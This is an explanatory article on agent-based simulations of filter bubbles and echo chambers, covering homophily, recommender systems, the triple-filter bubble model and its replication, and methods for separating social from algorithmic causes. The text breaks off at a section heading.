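# Agent-based models of the social and technological causes of filter bubbles

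## What is a filter bubble, and why simulate one?

A filter bubble is the narrowed selection of information that a person receives or takes in. The American internet activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser made the term popular with his 2011 book, *The Filter Bubble*, in which he blamed the narrowing on the personalisation software of search engines and social networks. People also narrow their information without software, by reading what they like and befriending people who resemble them, and researchers have since argued about how much each cause contributes. One of their tools is the agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individuals follow stated rules and the researcher observes the pattern they produce together.

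Pariser's founding example dates from the spring of 2010, when he asked two friends to search for "BP" while the Deepwater Horizon well was leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Both were educated, left-leaning women from the American Northeast, but one got links about the spill on the first page of results and the other got none, apart from an advertisement by BP. *Through the Newsfeed Glass* (Figà Talamanca and Arfini, 2022) sets out the mechanism by which Pariser explained such differences in three steps. A user engages with some content. An algorithm infers the user's preferences from this. The algorithm then supplies new content that fits those preferences, at the expense of whatever the user passed over, and the cycle repeats. On Pariser's account, someone with Facebook friends on the left and the right who clicks mostly on posts from the left will see fewer and fewer posts from the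 right.

Studies have found little support for the claim about search engines. *Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019) cites three from 2018, covering the United States and Germany, in which people with different interests got largely the same results from Google. By then Pariser had moved on to social media feeds, where the evidence is more mixed.

### Echo chambers and selective exposure

An echo chamber is a group of people whose filter bubbles largely overlap and who mostly hear one another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea in a 2001 book, ten years before Pariser's. Many writers now use the two terms interchangeably, partly because, as Bruns notes, neither Pariser nor Sunstein defined their own term clearly. For Figà Talamanca and Arfini, algorithms create a filter bubble around an individual, while the members of a community create an echo chamber themselves and can do so offline.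 In Bruns's minimal definitions, an echo chamber emerges when people prefer to connect with each other, for instance by following, and exclude outsiders. A filter bubble emerges when they prefer to communicate with each other, for instance by commenting. Under these definitions, groups form both, and neither requires an algorithm.

A simulation meant to find the causes of filter bubbles needs the wide definition given at the start, which leaves the cause open. If a filter bubble were by definition something an algorithm produces, nobody could discover that friends or habits had produced one.

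Selective exposure is a person's own preference for agreeable information, with no algorithm involved. Long before the internet, people practised it by buying only the newspaper that matched their politics. It differs from selective avoidance, which is making an effort to keep disagreeable information out. In a later chapter, also called *Filter Bubble*, Bruns stresses that selective exposure does not imply selective avoidance, because committed partisans often seek out the other side's sources, if only to rebut them. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, quote a finding that visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. People who strongly prefer agreeable material can therefore still use a fairly mixed range of sources,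 and a model that treats preference as avoidance will produce bubbles that are too closed.

### Homophily

Much of what people read and hear comes through other people, so it matters who their contacts are. Connected people tend to be alike, a tendency called homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed several decades of research and found homophily in marriage, friendship, work ties and acquaintance. In one national survey in the United States, only 8% of adults who named at least two people with whom they discussed important matters named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the diversity that random choice would have given.

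Homophily has two sources. One is that people choose others like themselves. Experiments show that people are attracted to those they perceive as similar, and schoolchildren are quicker to drop friends of another race or sex than friends who resemble them. The other is that people befriend whoever is nearby, and people who are near each other are usually already alike. McPherson and colleagues call space "perhaps the most basic source of homophily" and report that even the layout of streets and dormitory halls has an effect. Schools sort children by age and, through ability classes, by background. In one study, 88% of third-graders' friendships were with children in their own grade.

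Sociologists make a related distinction between baseline homophily, the likeness that chance alone would produce given who is available, and inbreeding homophily, any likeness beyond that. Suppose 80% of a town holds one political view. If residents with that view made friends at random, about 80% of their friends would share it, which is the baseline. If 95% of their friends actually share it, the extra 15 points are inbreeding homophily. McPherson and colleagues warn against attributing those 15 points to choice, because the residents may simply live on the same streets or attend the same churches. The roles of choice and circumstance can also differ from trait to trait within one setting. In research on voluntary associations, the make-up of the groups accounted for much of the likeness in sex, age and occupational prestige, while members' choices within the groups mattered more for likeness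 in education.

The evidence is less clear for politics. Adults do tend to associate with people of their own political orientation, but this may be because they choose friends of similar class or religion, who tend to share their politics. They also overestimate how much their friends agree with them, since friends often don't discuss their disagreements. This should inflate the similarity people report in surveys, yet in a Pew survey before the 2016 American election, cited by Bruns, only 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks held similar political beliefs.

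### Two kinds of recommender

On a social platform, software acts alongside these human tendencies in two ways. A content recommender is an algorithm that chooses what a user sees, such as the posts in a feed or the next video. It may pick items similar to those the user chose before (content-based filtering), items that users with similar histories chose (collaborative filtering), or popular items, in which case everyone sees much the same thing.

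A link recommender is an algorithm that suggests which people a user should connect to. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) audits the role of one such algorithm, Twitter's friend recommender, in forming political echo chambers. Link recommenders act over a longer time scale than content recommenders, which choose content afresh for each screen. Once a user accepts a suggested contact, that person stays in the user's network, bringing in everything they post afterwards.

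### Three measurements under one name

Researchers disagree about how large an effect recommenders have partly because they disagree about what to measure. Pariser's book raises several concerns: that people indoctrinate themselves with their own ideas, that they lose chance encounters, that their existing biases grow stronger, and that stories about sex, power and gossip crowd out the rest. Researchers who wanted to test the idea had to decide for themselves what would count as evidence of a bubble.

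*Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) examined those decisions. The team searched four databases for work published between 2011 and the end of 2024 that combined the term "filter bubble" with words for personalisation. The search returned 961 records, or 626 without duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts left 313, and screening full texts left 116. The team coded 40 of these in four rounds of ten, noting which parts of the information environment each study modelled, where it looked for the bubble and what it varied. They drew the first ten at random and chose the later rounds to fill gaps, for instance with work from outside computer science. They stopped when new papers added no new categories. One team member then applied the scheme to seven papers published after 2024, and it needed no changes.

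The 40 studies measure three things, and a single study can measure more than one. Some measure what the algorithm shows. The team's own earlier work, for example, measured the range of topics and political views in the recommendations of two news websites. Others measure what users consume. Anwar and co-workers simulated users in 2024 and computed how varied each user's consumption was and how much users differed from one another. Others measure what users come to prefer. In 2022, Gausen and co-workers compared four algorithms by how users' preferences changed over repeated rounds, and also recorded what the algorithms showed.

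The measurements can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A city plans to ban cars from its centre, and Ruth follows the dispute in a news app.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Articles the app shows Ruth | 10 for the ban, 10 against | 16 for, 4 against |
| Articles Ruth reads | 5 for, 5 against | 4 for, 4 against |
| Ten articles Ruth would pick with a free hand | 5 for, 5 against | 2 for, 8 against |

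Researchers can correctly reach different conclusions depending on what they measure. There is a bubble in favour of the ban in the app's output, no bubble in what Ruth reads, and a bubble against the ban in what she says she would like to read. The table also does not show why Ruth's preference moved. The four articles against the ban may have persuaded her, or her sister may own a shop in the affected street.

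Albert and colleagues chose papers to fill out categories, so the 40 studies cannot be used to estimate how common each measurement is. They also observe that, whichever of the three they measure, researchers mostly vary the algorithm and seldom the interface, the stock of available items, or the editors and advertisers who intervene. Some of that emphasis comes from the selection, since the team excluded papers that did not focus on recommender systems. About half of the coded studies do not model the user's social surroundings, so they cannot identify a social cause, whatever their data.

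### Why simulate

Ruth's case also shows why records from a real platform can't establish what causes a filter bubble. Suppose a platform's logs show that four fifths of the posts in a user's feed agree with that user. The user may have followed like-minded people, clicked on agreeable posts until the ranking software responded, or connected online with neighbours who already agreed. Each history would produce the same record. Stray and colleagues describe a loop between what users engage with, what the platform shows them and what they think. The recommender controls only the link from engagement to what the platform shows. Psychology and social surroundings govern the rest, and observational data alone cannot separate the two contributions. Experiments on live platforms can, if researchers get access to real users and can wait long enough for an effect to show.

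An agent-based model lets the researcher separate the social and technological causes. Its agents are simulated people, each with a few attributes, such as an opinion between −1 and +1, a list of friends and a memory that holds ten news items. Rules determine what an agent does. For example, it might accept an item whose position is close to its own opinion, discard the oldest item in memory and pass the new one on to its friends. In each time step, every agent applies the rules once. At the end, the researcher computes an outcome measure, such as the average share of items in memory that fall on the agent's own side of zero. Some starting values may come from data on real people, but the rules produce the final pattern, which the researcher often could not have predicted by reading them.

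The recommender is one of the model's rules, so the researcher can remove it. A counterfactual run repeats a simulation with one mechanism switched off and everything else unchanged, including the starting opinions and friendships. As an invented example, suppose the average share of agreeable items starts at 50% and rises to 90% with a content recommender, but to 80% without one. The agents' habits and friends would have produced 30 of the 40 points of narrowing anyway, and the recommender adds 10. Since most models involve chance, researchers run each version many times and compare the averages. They can also record all three quantities that Albert and colleagues distinguish, for every agent at every step, which hardly any platform study does.

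The answer holds only for the rules in the model, and some rules determine it in advance. In the simulations of *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system* (2024), confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to information that fits one's beliefs, was enough to drive agents' attitudes apart with no network and no algorithm. The researchers then represented both echo chambers and filter bubbles as a higher chance of meeting information that confirms what the agent believes. With this change, polarisation, the division of opinions into camps that are far apart, came faster and went further. But a model built that way cannot be used to separate the effects of friends from those of algorithms, because it represents both in the same way. Comparing them requires a separate rule for each, as in *The triple-filter bubble* (Geschke, Lorenz and Holtz, 2019), which models filters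 at the individual, social and technological levels.

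## How does the triple-filter bubble model work, and what did it find?

The triple-filter bubble model, by Daniel Geschke, Jan Lorenz and Peter Holtz, simulates 500 people who receive news, remember some of it and form their attitudes from what they remember. It is named after three filters. The individual filter is a person's tendency to take in only information that fits what they already think. The social filter is the network of friends who pass information on, and the technological filter is a content recommender. Geschke and colleagues wrote the model in NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based models, and published the code.

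### Attitudes as averages of remembered news

Each agent has a position in a square attitude space whose two axes run from −1 to +1. One axis might measure views on taxation and the other views on immigration. News items, called "bits of information" in the model, have positions in the same space. Agents start at random points with nothing in memory, and new items appear as the simulation runs.

An agent's attitude is the average position of the items it remembers. If an agent remembers three items, at (0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.2), its attitude is (0.2, 0.2). If it accepts a fourth item at (0.4, 0.2), its attitude moves to (0.25, 0.2), a quarter of the way towards the new item. *Filter bubbles in an agent-based model where agents update their worldviews* (Lorenz and Gunes, 2025) gives the baseline memory capacity as twenty items. Once its memory is full, an agent forgets one item at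 random for each one it accepts, so each accepted item moves its attitude, on average, one twentieth of the way towards that item.

The averaging rule doesn't include an agent's starting attitude, though that attitude does affect which items the agent accepts first. When an agent accepts its first item, it therefore moves to that item's position, and nothing later pulls it back to where it began.

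All influence in the model is also assimilative, meaning that it moves an agent's attitude towards the information encountered. Rejected items have no effect, so there is no repulsive influence pushing agents away from views they dislike. An agent's attitude can therefore never be more extreme than the most extreme items in its memory. Geschke and colleagues use "polarisation" to mean that agents gather into separate groups, which need not sit at the edges of the square.

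Ruth, the invented news reader from the previous section, could not exist in this model. Her preference moved even though her reading was balanced, but an agent in the model with the same reading would hold a position in the middle.

### The acceptance rule

Whether an agent accepts an item depends on the distance *d* between the item and the agent's attitude, measured as a straight line. The probability of acceptance is

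P(d) = Δ^δ / (d^δ + Δ^δ)

The parameter Δ (capital delta) is the latitude of acceptance, the distance from a person's own attitude within which new information is likely to be accepted. At *d* = Δ the two terms in the denominator are equal, so the probability is always one half. The exponent δ (small delta) sets how sharply the probability falls around that point. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by Δ^δ gives 1 / (1 + (d/Δ)^δ). The baseline model uses Δ = 0.3 and δ = 20. For an item at distance 0.25, d/Δ is 0.833 and (d/Δ)^δ is 0.026, so the probability is 1/1.026, or 0.975.

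| Distance from the agent's attitude | Probability of acceptance, δ = 20 | Probability of acceptance, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.9997 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.59 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.000001 | 0.20 |

For comparison, the right-hand column shows a much less strict agent. With δ = 20, the rule is close to bounded confidence, under which people are influenced only by opinions within a fixed distance of their own.

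A latitude of 0.3 gives an agent a circle of acceptance with an area of about 0.28, while the whole square has an area of 4. An agent away from the edges therefore accepts about 7% of items that appear at random points. If it meets one random item in each time step, it needs about 280 steps to fill its memory, and afterwards it replaces one remembered item roughly every 14 steps. A run lasts 10,000 steps, long enough to renew the whole memory about 36 times.

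### Twelve scenarios

Geschke and colleagues vary where new information comes from and what agents do with it. There are four possible sources. Under individual discovery, each agent finds items on its own. Under central news, one new item per step reaches all 500 agents, as a national broadcast would. The other two sources are content recommenders, one supplying each agent with items close to its attitude and the other with distant items.

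Each agent also has about 20 friends, and the simulations use three social settings. In the first, agents do not post. In the second, every agent sends one item from its memory to all its friends in each step, and the friends apply the acceptance rule to it as they would to any other item. In the third, agents post and also refriend, replacing friends whose posts do not suit them. Combining the four sources with these three settings gives twelve scenarios.

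For each scenario, the researchers compute the average distance from an agent to the items in its memory, to the other agents who remember the same items, and to its friends. In his slides *On Communicative Mechanisms Producing Filter Bubbles*, Lorenz calls these the cognitive bubble, the info-sharer bubble and the social bubble. A small distance means a tight bubble. In the terms used so far, the distance to items measures the filter bubble, the distance to sharers shows whether there are echo chambers, and the distance to friends measures homophily.

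Lorenz and Gunes compare an agent's average distance to the information in its memory with its average distance to sharers, the other agents who remember some of the same items. Filter bubbles tend to exist when the distance to sharers is smaller. For example, an agent at the centre of the square that remembers two items, at (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0), has an average distance to information of 0.2. If one other agent, at (0.4, 0), remembers the right-hand item and another, at (−0.3, 0), remembers the left-hand one, the average distance to sharers is 0.35. Shared news then puts the agent in contact with people whose views differ from its own by more than the news does. If the two sharers are instead at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), the average distance to sharers falls to 0.1, and everyone who remembers any of the same news holds views close to the agent's own.

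All three distances concern what agents have taken in or whom they know, whereas many studies of real recommenders measure what users were shown. Under central news every agent sees the same items, so a study of exposure would find no filter bubble.

### What happened in the simulations

The main results for the spread of attitudes are these.

| Source of new information | Posting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
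| Individual discovery | No | No clusters |
| Central news | No | Clusters that still share some information |
| Central news | Yes | Disconnected clusters |
| Close recommendations | No | Disconnected clusters |

With individual discovery, agents' bias toward information close to their own position is not enough to produce echo chambers in this model. Every agent applies the acceptance rule and has a filter bubble. The items an agent accepts lie about 0.2 away from it on average, while a random item lies about 0.77 away from an agent at the centre of the square. But each agent's bubble forms around a different point. Acceptable items appear equally often on all sides, so an agent drifts a little in one direction and then in another, independently of its neighbours.

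Central news links agents whose latitudes of acceptance overlap. For two agents 0.1 apart, the overlap is about 79%, so they accept mostly the same items and their averages move together. The overlap falls to about 39% at a distance of 0.3 and 8% at 0.5, and is practically nil beyond 0.6. Agents who come close to each other therefore tend to stay close, while those far apart move independently. Clusters form without any communication between agents or algorithmic selection of news. A few agents between the clusters accept items that people on both sides also remember, which keeps the clusters indirectly connected.

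Whether the clustering under central news counts as an echo chamber depends on the definition. Geschke and colleagues conclude that echo chambers emerge without any social or technological filter, as long as a large part of the population receives news from a central source. Lorenz and Gunes describe the same situation more cautiously as "some clustering" and find pronounced filter bubbles only when agents post. If an echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear one another, the second description fits better, because agents under central news hear the broadcaster and not one another.

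Recommending only items close to each agent's attitude separates the clusters even when no one posts. The broadcaster sends everyone items from the whole square, including some that fall between two clusters and that agents on the edge of either may accept. A recommender that supplies only close items gives those agents fewer of these in-between items. The model's recommender also uses each agent's exact attitude, which real software has to infer from behavior.

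Most recommendations of distant items change neither an agent's memory nor its attitude, because the agent rejects them. An agent has about a 0.3% chance of accepting an item 0.4 away and a one-in-a-million chance of accepting an item 0.6 away. These low chances result from the strict acceptance rule, whereas an agent with δ = 2 would accept one in five items at a distance of 0.6.

Geschke and colleagues conclude that social and technological filters produce "even more distinct and less interconnected echo chambers" than the individual filter alone. Comparing a few scenarios cannot establish how much each filter contributes to the effect. The conclusion also applies to a latitude of 0.3, and the results change at 0.5.

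### Why posting closes the clusters

The model assigns friends without regard to attitude, so a typical agent's 20 friends are scattered across the square and send it posts from all parts of it. Posting still produces disconnected clusters. Lorenz and Gunes explain that the network produces these clusters "not by filtering information but by enabling the reposting of existing opinions".

The difference lies in where the items come from. Newly created items appear at random points, so they pull an agent in no particular direction. Posts come from other agents' memories, so they are more common where there are more agents. For example, an agent might sit between two loose groups, one of 45 agents and one of 25, that differ in size only by chance and whose items are all just within its reach. With 20 friends picked at random from the population, the agent has on average 1.8 friends in the larger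 group and 1.0 in the smaller. It receives almost twice as many acceptable posts from the larger group, so its average shifts that way, and it soon posts that group's items itself. The larger group now has 46 members, and the next agent in the middle is pulled slightly more strongly toward it.

Posting also makes it hard for new information to reconnect the groups, because in each step an agent receives one new item and, on average, twenty reposted ones. Lorenz and Gunes write that new items which might bridge two groups "drown" among the reposts.

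Some rough arithmetic shows how. Suppose an agent accepts posts only from the four of its twenty friends who belong to its cluster. It takes in four items per step and forgets four of the twenty in its memory, so an item survives for about five steps. In each step the agent posts one of its twenty items at random, so it posts any given item about 0.25 times on average before forgetting it. Each post reaches four friends who would accept it, so an ordinary item from the middle of the cluster leaves about one new copy, just enough to replace itself. A new item in the gap between two clusters, which only two of the four friends would accept, leaves about half a copy on average and usually disappears within a few steps.

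This explanation depends on the ratio of old to new material. In each step of the model, every agent posts but only one new item arrives. On a platform where most people seldom post, or where news outlets supply most of the content, fewer reposts would compete with each new item, and the bridging items would have a better chance.

### Refriending changes the friends and little else

When agents can replace their friends, they end up with friends like themselves. In the published results, this refriending reduces the average distance to friends from 0.520 to 0.038, but the bubble in the information that agents hold remains almost unchanged.

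The acceptance rule explains why. In the arithmetic above, sixteen of the agent's twenty friends were outside its cluster, and the agent was already rejecting their posts. Replacing them with sixteen members of the cluster gives the agent more acceptable posts, but they contain the same kind of items it was already getting from the cluster.

Refriending therefore produces strong homophily, which is a consequence of the bubble and contributes hardly anything to it. The friendship network is almost completely segregated in the run with refriending, while friends hold widely differing views in the run without it, yet the information bubbles are nearly the same size in both. A segregated network alone therefore doesn't show that friends caused the bubbles.

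This result depends, though, on how friends influence each other in the model. A friend can change an agent's views only through items, and only if the item is already close to what the agent thinks, so an agent can keep a friend for thousands of steps without being influenced by them. Someone who trusts a friend might accept an article from that friend that they would reject from a stranger. If so, dropping the friend would matter more.

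### Two limits of the published results

The results table in the 2019 article reports one run of each scenario, so it cannot show how much the outcomes would vary across repeated runs. Chance affects the starting positions, the friendships, the positions of new items, the acceptance of items near the boundary and the choice of what to forget or post. The drop from 0.520 to 0.038 is too large for this to matter much, but small differences between scenarios are less reliable, and "almost unchanged" could hide a modest effect in either direction. The broad contrast between posting and no posting has some independent support, since Lorenz and Gunes show it again in a simplified version of the model, with one example run of each kind.

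The other limit is the starting network. Friendships begin in groups, but two members of a group are no more likely to share attitudes than two strangers. McPherson and colleagues documented that real friendships form among people who already resemble each other, so the simulated agents start with far more varied friends than most people have. This helps the experiment, because any likeness between friends at the end must have arisen during the run. But it leaves out the case where a platform arrives in a society whose friends already tend to share attitudes. Chueca Del Cerro (2024), in *The power of social networks and social media's filter bubble*, simulated both kinds of network and found more polarisation when the network started homophilous than when it started random.

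### The Amsterdam replication

In *The Bubble Machine*, Fuckner, Bašić and colleagues (2022), a group at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, rebuilt the model with a recommender closer to those on real platforms. They programmed it in Mesa, a Python library for agent-based models, and added a web interface where users can set the number of agents and friends, their cognitive preferences and the recommender. A grant from the Dutch SIDN fund paid for a public version, and the university's *The Bubble machine* (2024) lists journalists and activists as its intended users.

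The new recommender uses collaborative filtering. If two agents remember the same three items and one of them also remembers a fourth, the software can suggest the fourth to the other agent. It doesn't need either agent's position in the attitude space. Because it relies on agents having items in common, it couldn't make recommendations if everyone discovered news alone.

The group also added a fourth measure, the distance between an agent's innate (starting) attitude and its final one. It can show whether a cluster formed around agents who already thought that way or drew them in from elsewhere. The three original distances cannot show this because they describe only where agents are relative to information and to each other.

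Fuckner and colleagues report that their results resemble those of 2019. But *Algorithm curation and the emergence of filter bubbles*, an abstract on the same project presented seven months earlier, reports that neither a recommender nor a simple social network in which agents shared items reduced diversity. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 simulations, in which close recommendations and posting both led to disconnected clusters.

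Both findings could be correct if they concern different things. An agent in a closed cluster can remember twenty items spread as widely around it as before, so its personal diversity stays the same while the population breaks up. The acceptance rule also limits diversity before any recommender does, so the recommender has less left to reduce. But the abstract does not define diversity, and neither text gives figures for the comparison, so there is no way to tell whether the recommender, the measure or some other setting caused the difference. The replication is stronger evidence that the model can be rebuilt in another language than that its result holds for a realistic recommender.

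The abstract also reports that agents ended up closer to their innate attitudes with the recommender than when they selected items at random. The recommender kept agents near where they started, whereas the public often worries that recommenders shift people toward new views. Keeping people near their starting views can still do harm, for example if it stops them from correcting a mistaken belief. This effect fits Pariser's complaint that people indoctrinate themselves with their own ideas.

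The group then proposed that the recommender pick items at the boundary of a user's latitude of acceptance instead of the most suitable items. These would be close enough to be accepted and far enough away to challenge the user. Fuckner and colleagues observed that slight changes of this kind could increase the diversity of content.

The 2019 rules can be used to calculate where such items should lie. For an agent with a full memory, an accepted item at distance *d* moves the attitude by *d*/20 on average, and the agent accepts it with probability P(d), so the expected movement is P(d) × *d*/20. This is greatest at d = Δ(δ − 1)^(−1/δ), which is about 0.26 for the baseline values, where the chance of acceptance is 95%. An item at 0.10 is almost certain to be accepted but moves the agent less than half as far. An item at 0.35 would move the agent further, but the agent usually rejects it, so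 the expected movement is one sixteenth of the maximum. A recommender that chose items slightly too far away would therefore lose nearly all its effect. On a real platform, it would also have to estimate each user's latitude from behaviour, without knowing whether that latitude is the same for every topic.

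## How can a simulation tell social causes from technological ones?

A simulation can separate the causes of a filter bubble because researchers can rerun it with one cause changed or removed. Data from a real platform often fit several causes equally well. Social scientists had this problem before social media existed, when they tried to tell whether friends influence each other or were already alike when they met.

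### Why records of behaviour cannot separate the causes

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey. Ian's parents ask whether he would jump off a bridge if Joey did, and Ian says yes. Joey's example may have inspired him. Or they may have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and the taste for thrills behind that love also makes them both jump. Or they may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. Holding Joey back would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him, but someone who records only friendships and jumps sees the same pattern in all three cases.

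Their proof concerns unrecorded traits, such as a taste for thrills. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of how much he likes thrills. Since friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence of his friend Ian's taste, which affects what Ian does next. So Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's next action even if Ian pays no attention to Joey. Following the pair for longer, or taking Ian's own past behaviour into account, does not remove this link. Without strong assumptions about the hidden traits, no statistical method can work out from such records how much one friend influenced the other.

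Shalizi and Thomas then simulated 400 people who had no influence on one another. Each person had a hidden trait that affected both whom they knew and how their behaviour changed, and each named one friend. Other researchers had used one-way friendships, in which Ian names Joey but Joey does not name Ian, to argue that obesity spreads between friends. They reasoned that a stronger statistical link from Joey to Ian than from Ian to Joey is a sign of influence. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the estimated link was stronger from the named friend to the person who named them, even though the simulation included no influence.

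The opposite mistake is also possible. In another of their simulations, agents belonged to one of two social types, mostly knew their own type and made their first choice by flipping a coin. At each step, with rare exceptions, one agent copied the choice of a random neighbour. After 3,000 steps an agent's type predicted its choice, though type had no effect on choice in the model, and the direction of the association could reverse within a single run. A researcher who found this pattern on a news platform could easily mistake it for selective exposure. Users from one background might all read one side of a dispute because that side happened to spread among their friends.

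Richer data help only if they include the traits that affect both friendship and behavior. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a 2009 study in which Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan used 46 characteristics of instant-messaging users to compare people whose contacts had adopted an online service with similar people whose contacts had not. The effect of any unrecorded trait that influenced both friendship and adoption would still have been counted as social influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose weight then changes for the same reason. Researchers seldom have records of such events, and collecting them for a whole network is expensive.

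A recommender adds another cause that produces similar data. It learns from a user's past choices, so the user's preferences affect both what it shows and what the user then picks. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that this makes it hard to tell which choices came from preference and which from the recommendation. The same problem affects tests of recommenders. Many researchers use public data from MovieLens, a website that suggests films by collaborative filtering. Algorithms of that type will probably score better on this data because the site's users chose from lists that a similar algorithm had drawn up.

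### Counterfactual runs

Shalizi and Thomas suggest borrowing a method from biology. To test whether natural selection explains a trait, biologists build a neutral model that contains every relevant process except selection, and check whether chance alone could produce what they observe. A counterfactual run applies the same logic to a simulation by leaving out the recommender or the friendship network.

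To separate social causes from technological ones, a simulation must start its runs with and without the recommender from the same conditions. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) generated hundreds of random networks of 400 agents, ran each with and without a link recommender, and averaged the differences between the final results. Any similarity between friends at the start is the same in both runs, so it cancels out. *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for simulating recommenders, includes an experiment that tests every algorithm on the same users, items and preferences.

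Chance still affects the runs, and the effect can be large. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), the two outcome measures had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across simulations with the same settings. If a researcher ran each of two settings once, the results could easily differ by 0.1 even if the change in settings had no effect. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.01 takes about 200 independent runs of each setting.

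Switching off one cause shows its effect when all the others are present. To find its effect without them, researchers use a factorial design, in which they run the simulation with every combination of causes switched on and off. Two causes require four versions and three require eight. The 2025 simulations, for example, varied whether the ranking was personalised and whether it rewarded highlights, and personalisation alone produced more polarisation than the reward alone. All four versions are necessary because causes can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

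### Dividing the effect in the triple-filter model

The triple-filter model, in which agents remember only news close to their attitudes, shows how much interactions can matter. Geschke and colleagues did not divide the effect between posting and the recommender, so the shares below are a new calculation from the distances in their results table. The first set of figures gives the distance to sharers, and a smaller distance means a tighter echo chamber.

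| Source of new information | No posting | Posting |
|---|---|---|
| Central news | 0.285 | 0.044 |
| Close recommendations | 0.075 | 0.042 |

Together, posting and the recommender reduce the distance by 0.243, from 0.285 to 0.042. Adding the recommender first lowers it by 0.210, to 0.075, and posting then lowers it by only another 0.033. Adding posting first lowers it by 0.241, and the recommender then lowers it by another 0.002. The recommender is therefore responsible for 86% of the change or less than 1%, depending on the order.

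The effects of posting and the recommender overlap. Their separate effects add up to −0.451, which would take the distance below zero. Either mechanism is enough to break the population into disconnected clusters, and once that has happened, the other has little further effect. The interaction is the actual change when both operate minus the sum of the separate effects, which here is +0.208.

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, and the result is known as the Shapley value. With two causes it is

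recommender's share = ½ × [(recommender alone − neither) + (both − posting alone)]

The Shapley value assigns the recommender ½ × (−0.210 − 0.002) = −0.106 and posting ½ × (−0.241 − 0.033) = −0.137. These shares are convenient to report because they add up to the whole change. But each share is the cause's separate effect plus half of the interaction, and the simulation doesn't show that the interaction divides equally.

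The answer also changes with the reference case. If a researcher starts from the complete platform, with both mechanisms running, and removes one at a time, the distance rises by 0.002 without the recommender and by 0.033 without posting. Both mechanisms look almost harmless, though together they change the distance by 0.243. A researcher who starts from central news alone and adds one mechanism at a time would conclude that both are powerful.

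The recommender's share of the same change also depends on the scale used, falling from 44% to 36% if one compares proportional reductions (by averaging logarithms) instead of differences.

The shares change again when the filter bubble is measured by the distance to the information in memory. The next figures use this measure, with individual discovery as the reference case. The distance to sharers cannot be used with that reference case because, without posting, no two agents remember the same item.

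| Source of new information | No posting | Posting |
|---|---|---|
| Individual discovery | 0.182 | 0.150 |
| Close recommendations | 0.164 | 0.144 |

The recommender contributes −0.018 if added first and −0.006 if added second, averaging −0.012. Posting contributes −0.032 if added first and −0.020 if added second, averaging −0.026. The recommender's share of the total change is now 32%. The distance also falls by much less, 21% compared with 85% for the distance to sharers. The acceptance rule has already narrowed what agents remember, so posting and recommendations mainly change who else remembers it.

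Each scenario was run only once, so the smallest of these numbers, including the −0.002, may be due to chance. The large overlap in the first table is much less likely to be due to chance.

Which number to use depends on the question. If the question is what a recommender would do on a platform where people already post, the relevant order is posting first, and the average over both orders does not describe anything that could happen there. Timing within a run can matter too. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) started 100 agents from identical conditions and switched the recommender on at step 10 or step 40. Transitivity, the tendency of a user's contacts to be connected to each other, differed by about 10% (0.27 against 0.24). With 5,000 agents, the difference shrank to 6%.

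### Switches that change more than one thing

The calculation for central news has another weakness. Replacing central news with the recommender brings the news closer to each agent's attitude but also ends the common broadcast, and some of the −0.210 may come from that loss. Recommenders on real platforms do not usually replace broadcast news, so a better test would keep the broadcast and add recommendations to it.

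The experiments by Cinus and colleagues have a similar problem. To keep the number of friendships constant, an agent in their model drops one contact whenever it accepts a recommended one. In the standard version, it drops a contact at random. For one type of starting network, the recommender raises the correlation between agents' opinions and those of the people they follow by 0.08. In another version, agents are more likely to drop contacts who disagree with them, and the rise is 0.76. But agents drop contacts only when they accept recommendations, so they drop no one in the run without a recommender. The 0.76 therefore combines the effect of the recommender with that of a social habit, dropping people who disagree. Cinus and colleagues acknowledge that this habit can explain echo chambers by itself.

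A recommender that picks at random makes a cleaner control. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) compares three recommenders: one chooses posts with opinions close to the user's, one chooses posts by users with many contacts in common, and one chooses at random. Each supplies up to ten posts per step to agents, who can unfollow someone they disagree with and follow the author of an agreeable recommended post instead. Agents behave the same way in all three versions, so only the selection rule differs. At the start of a run, ten random posts will nearly always include at least one that an agent finds agreeable, so agents can still replace the people they unfollow. However, a random recommender still introduces people to strangers, which a platform without a recommender would not do. The comparison therefore measures the effect of selecting by similarity, and measuring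 the effect of having a recommender at all requires another run without one.

### A factorial design applied to Catalonia

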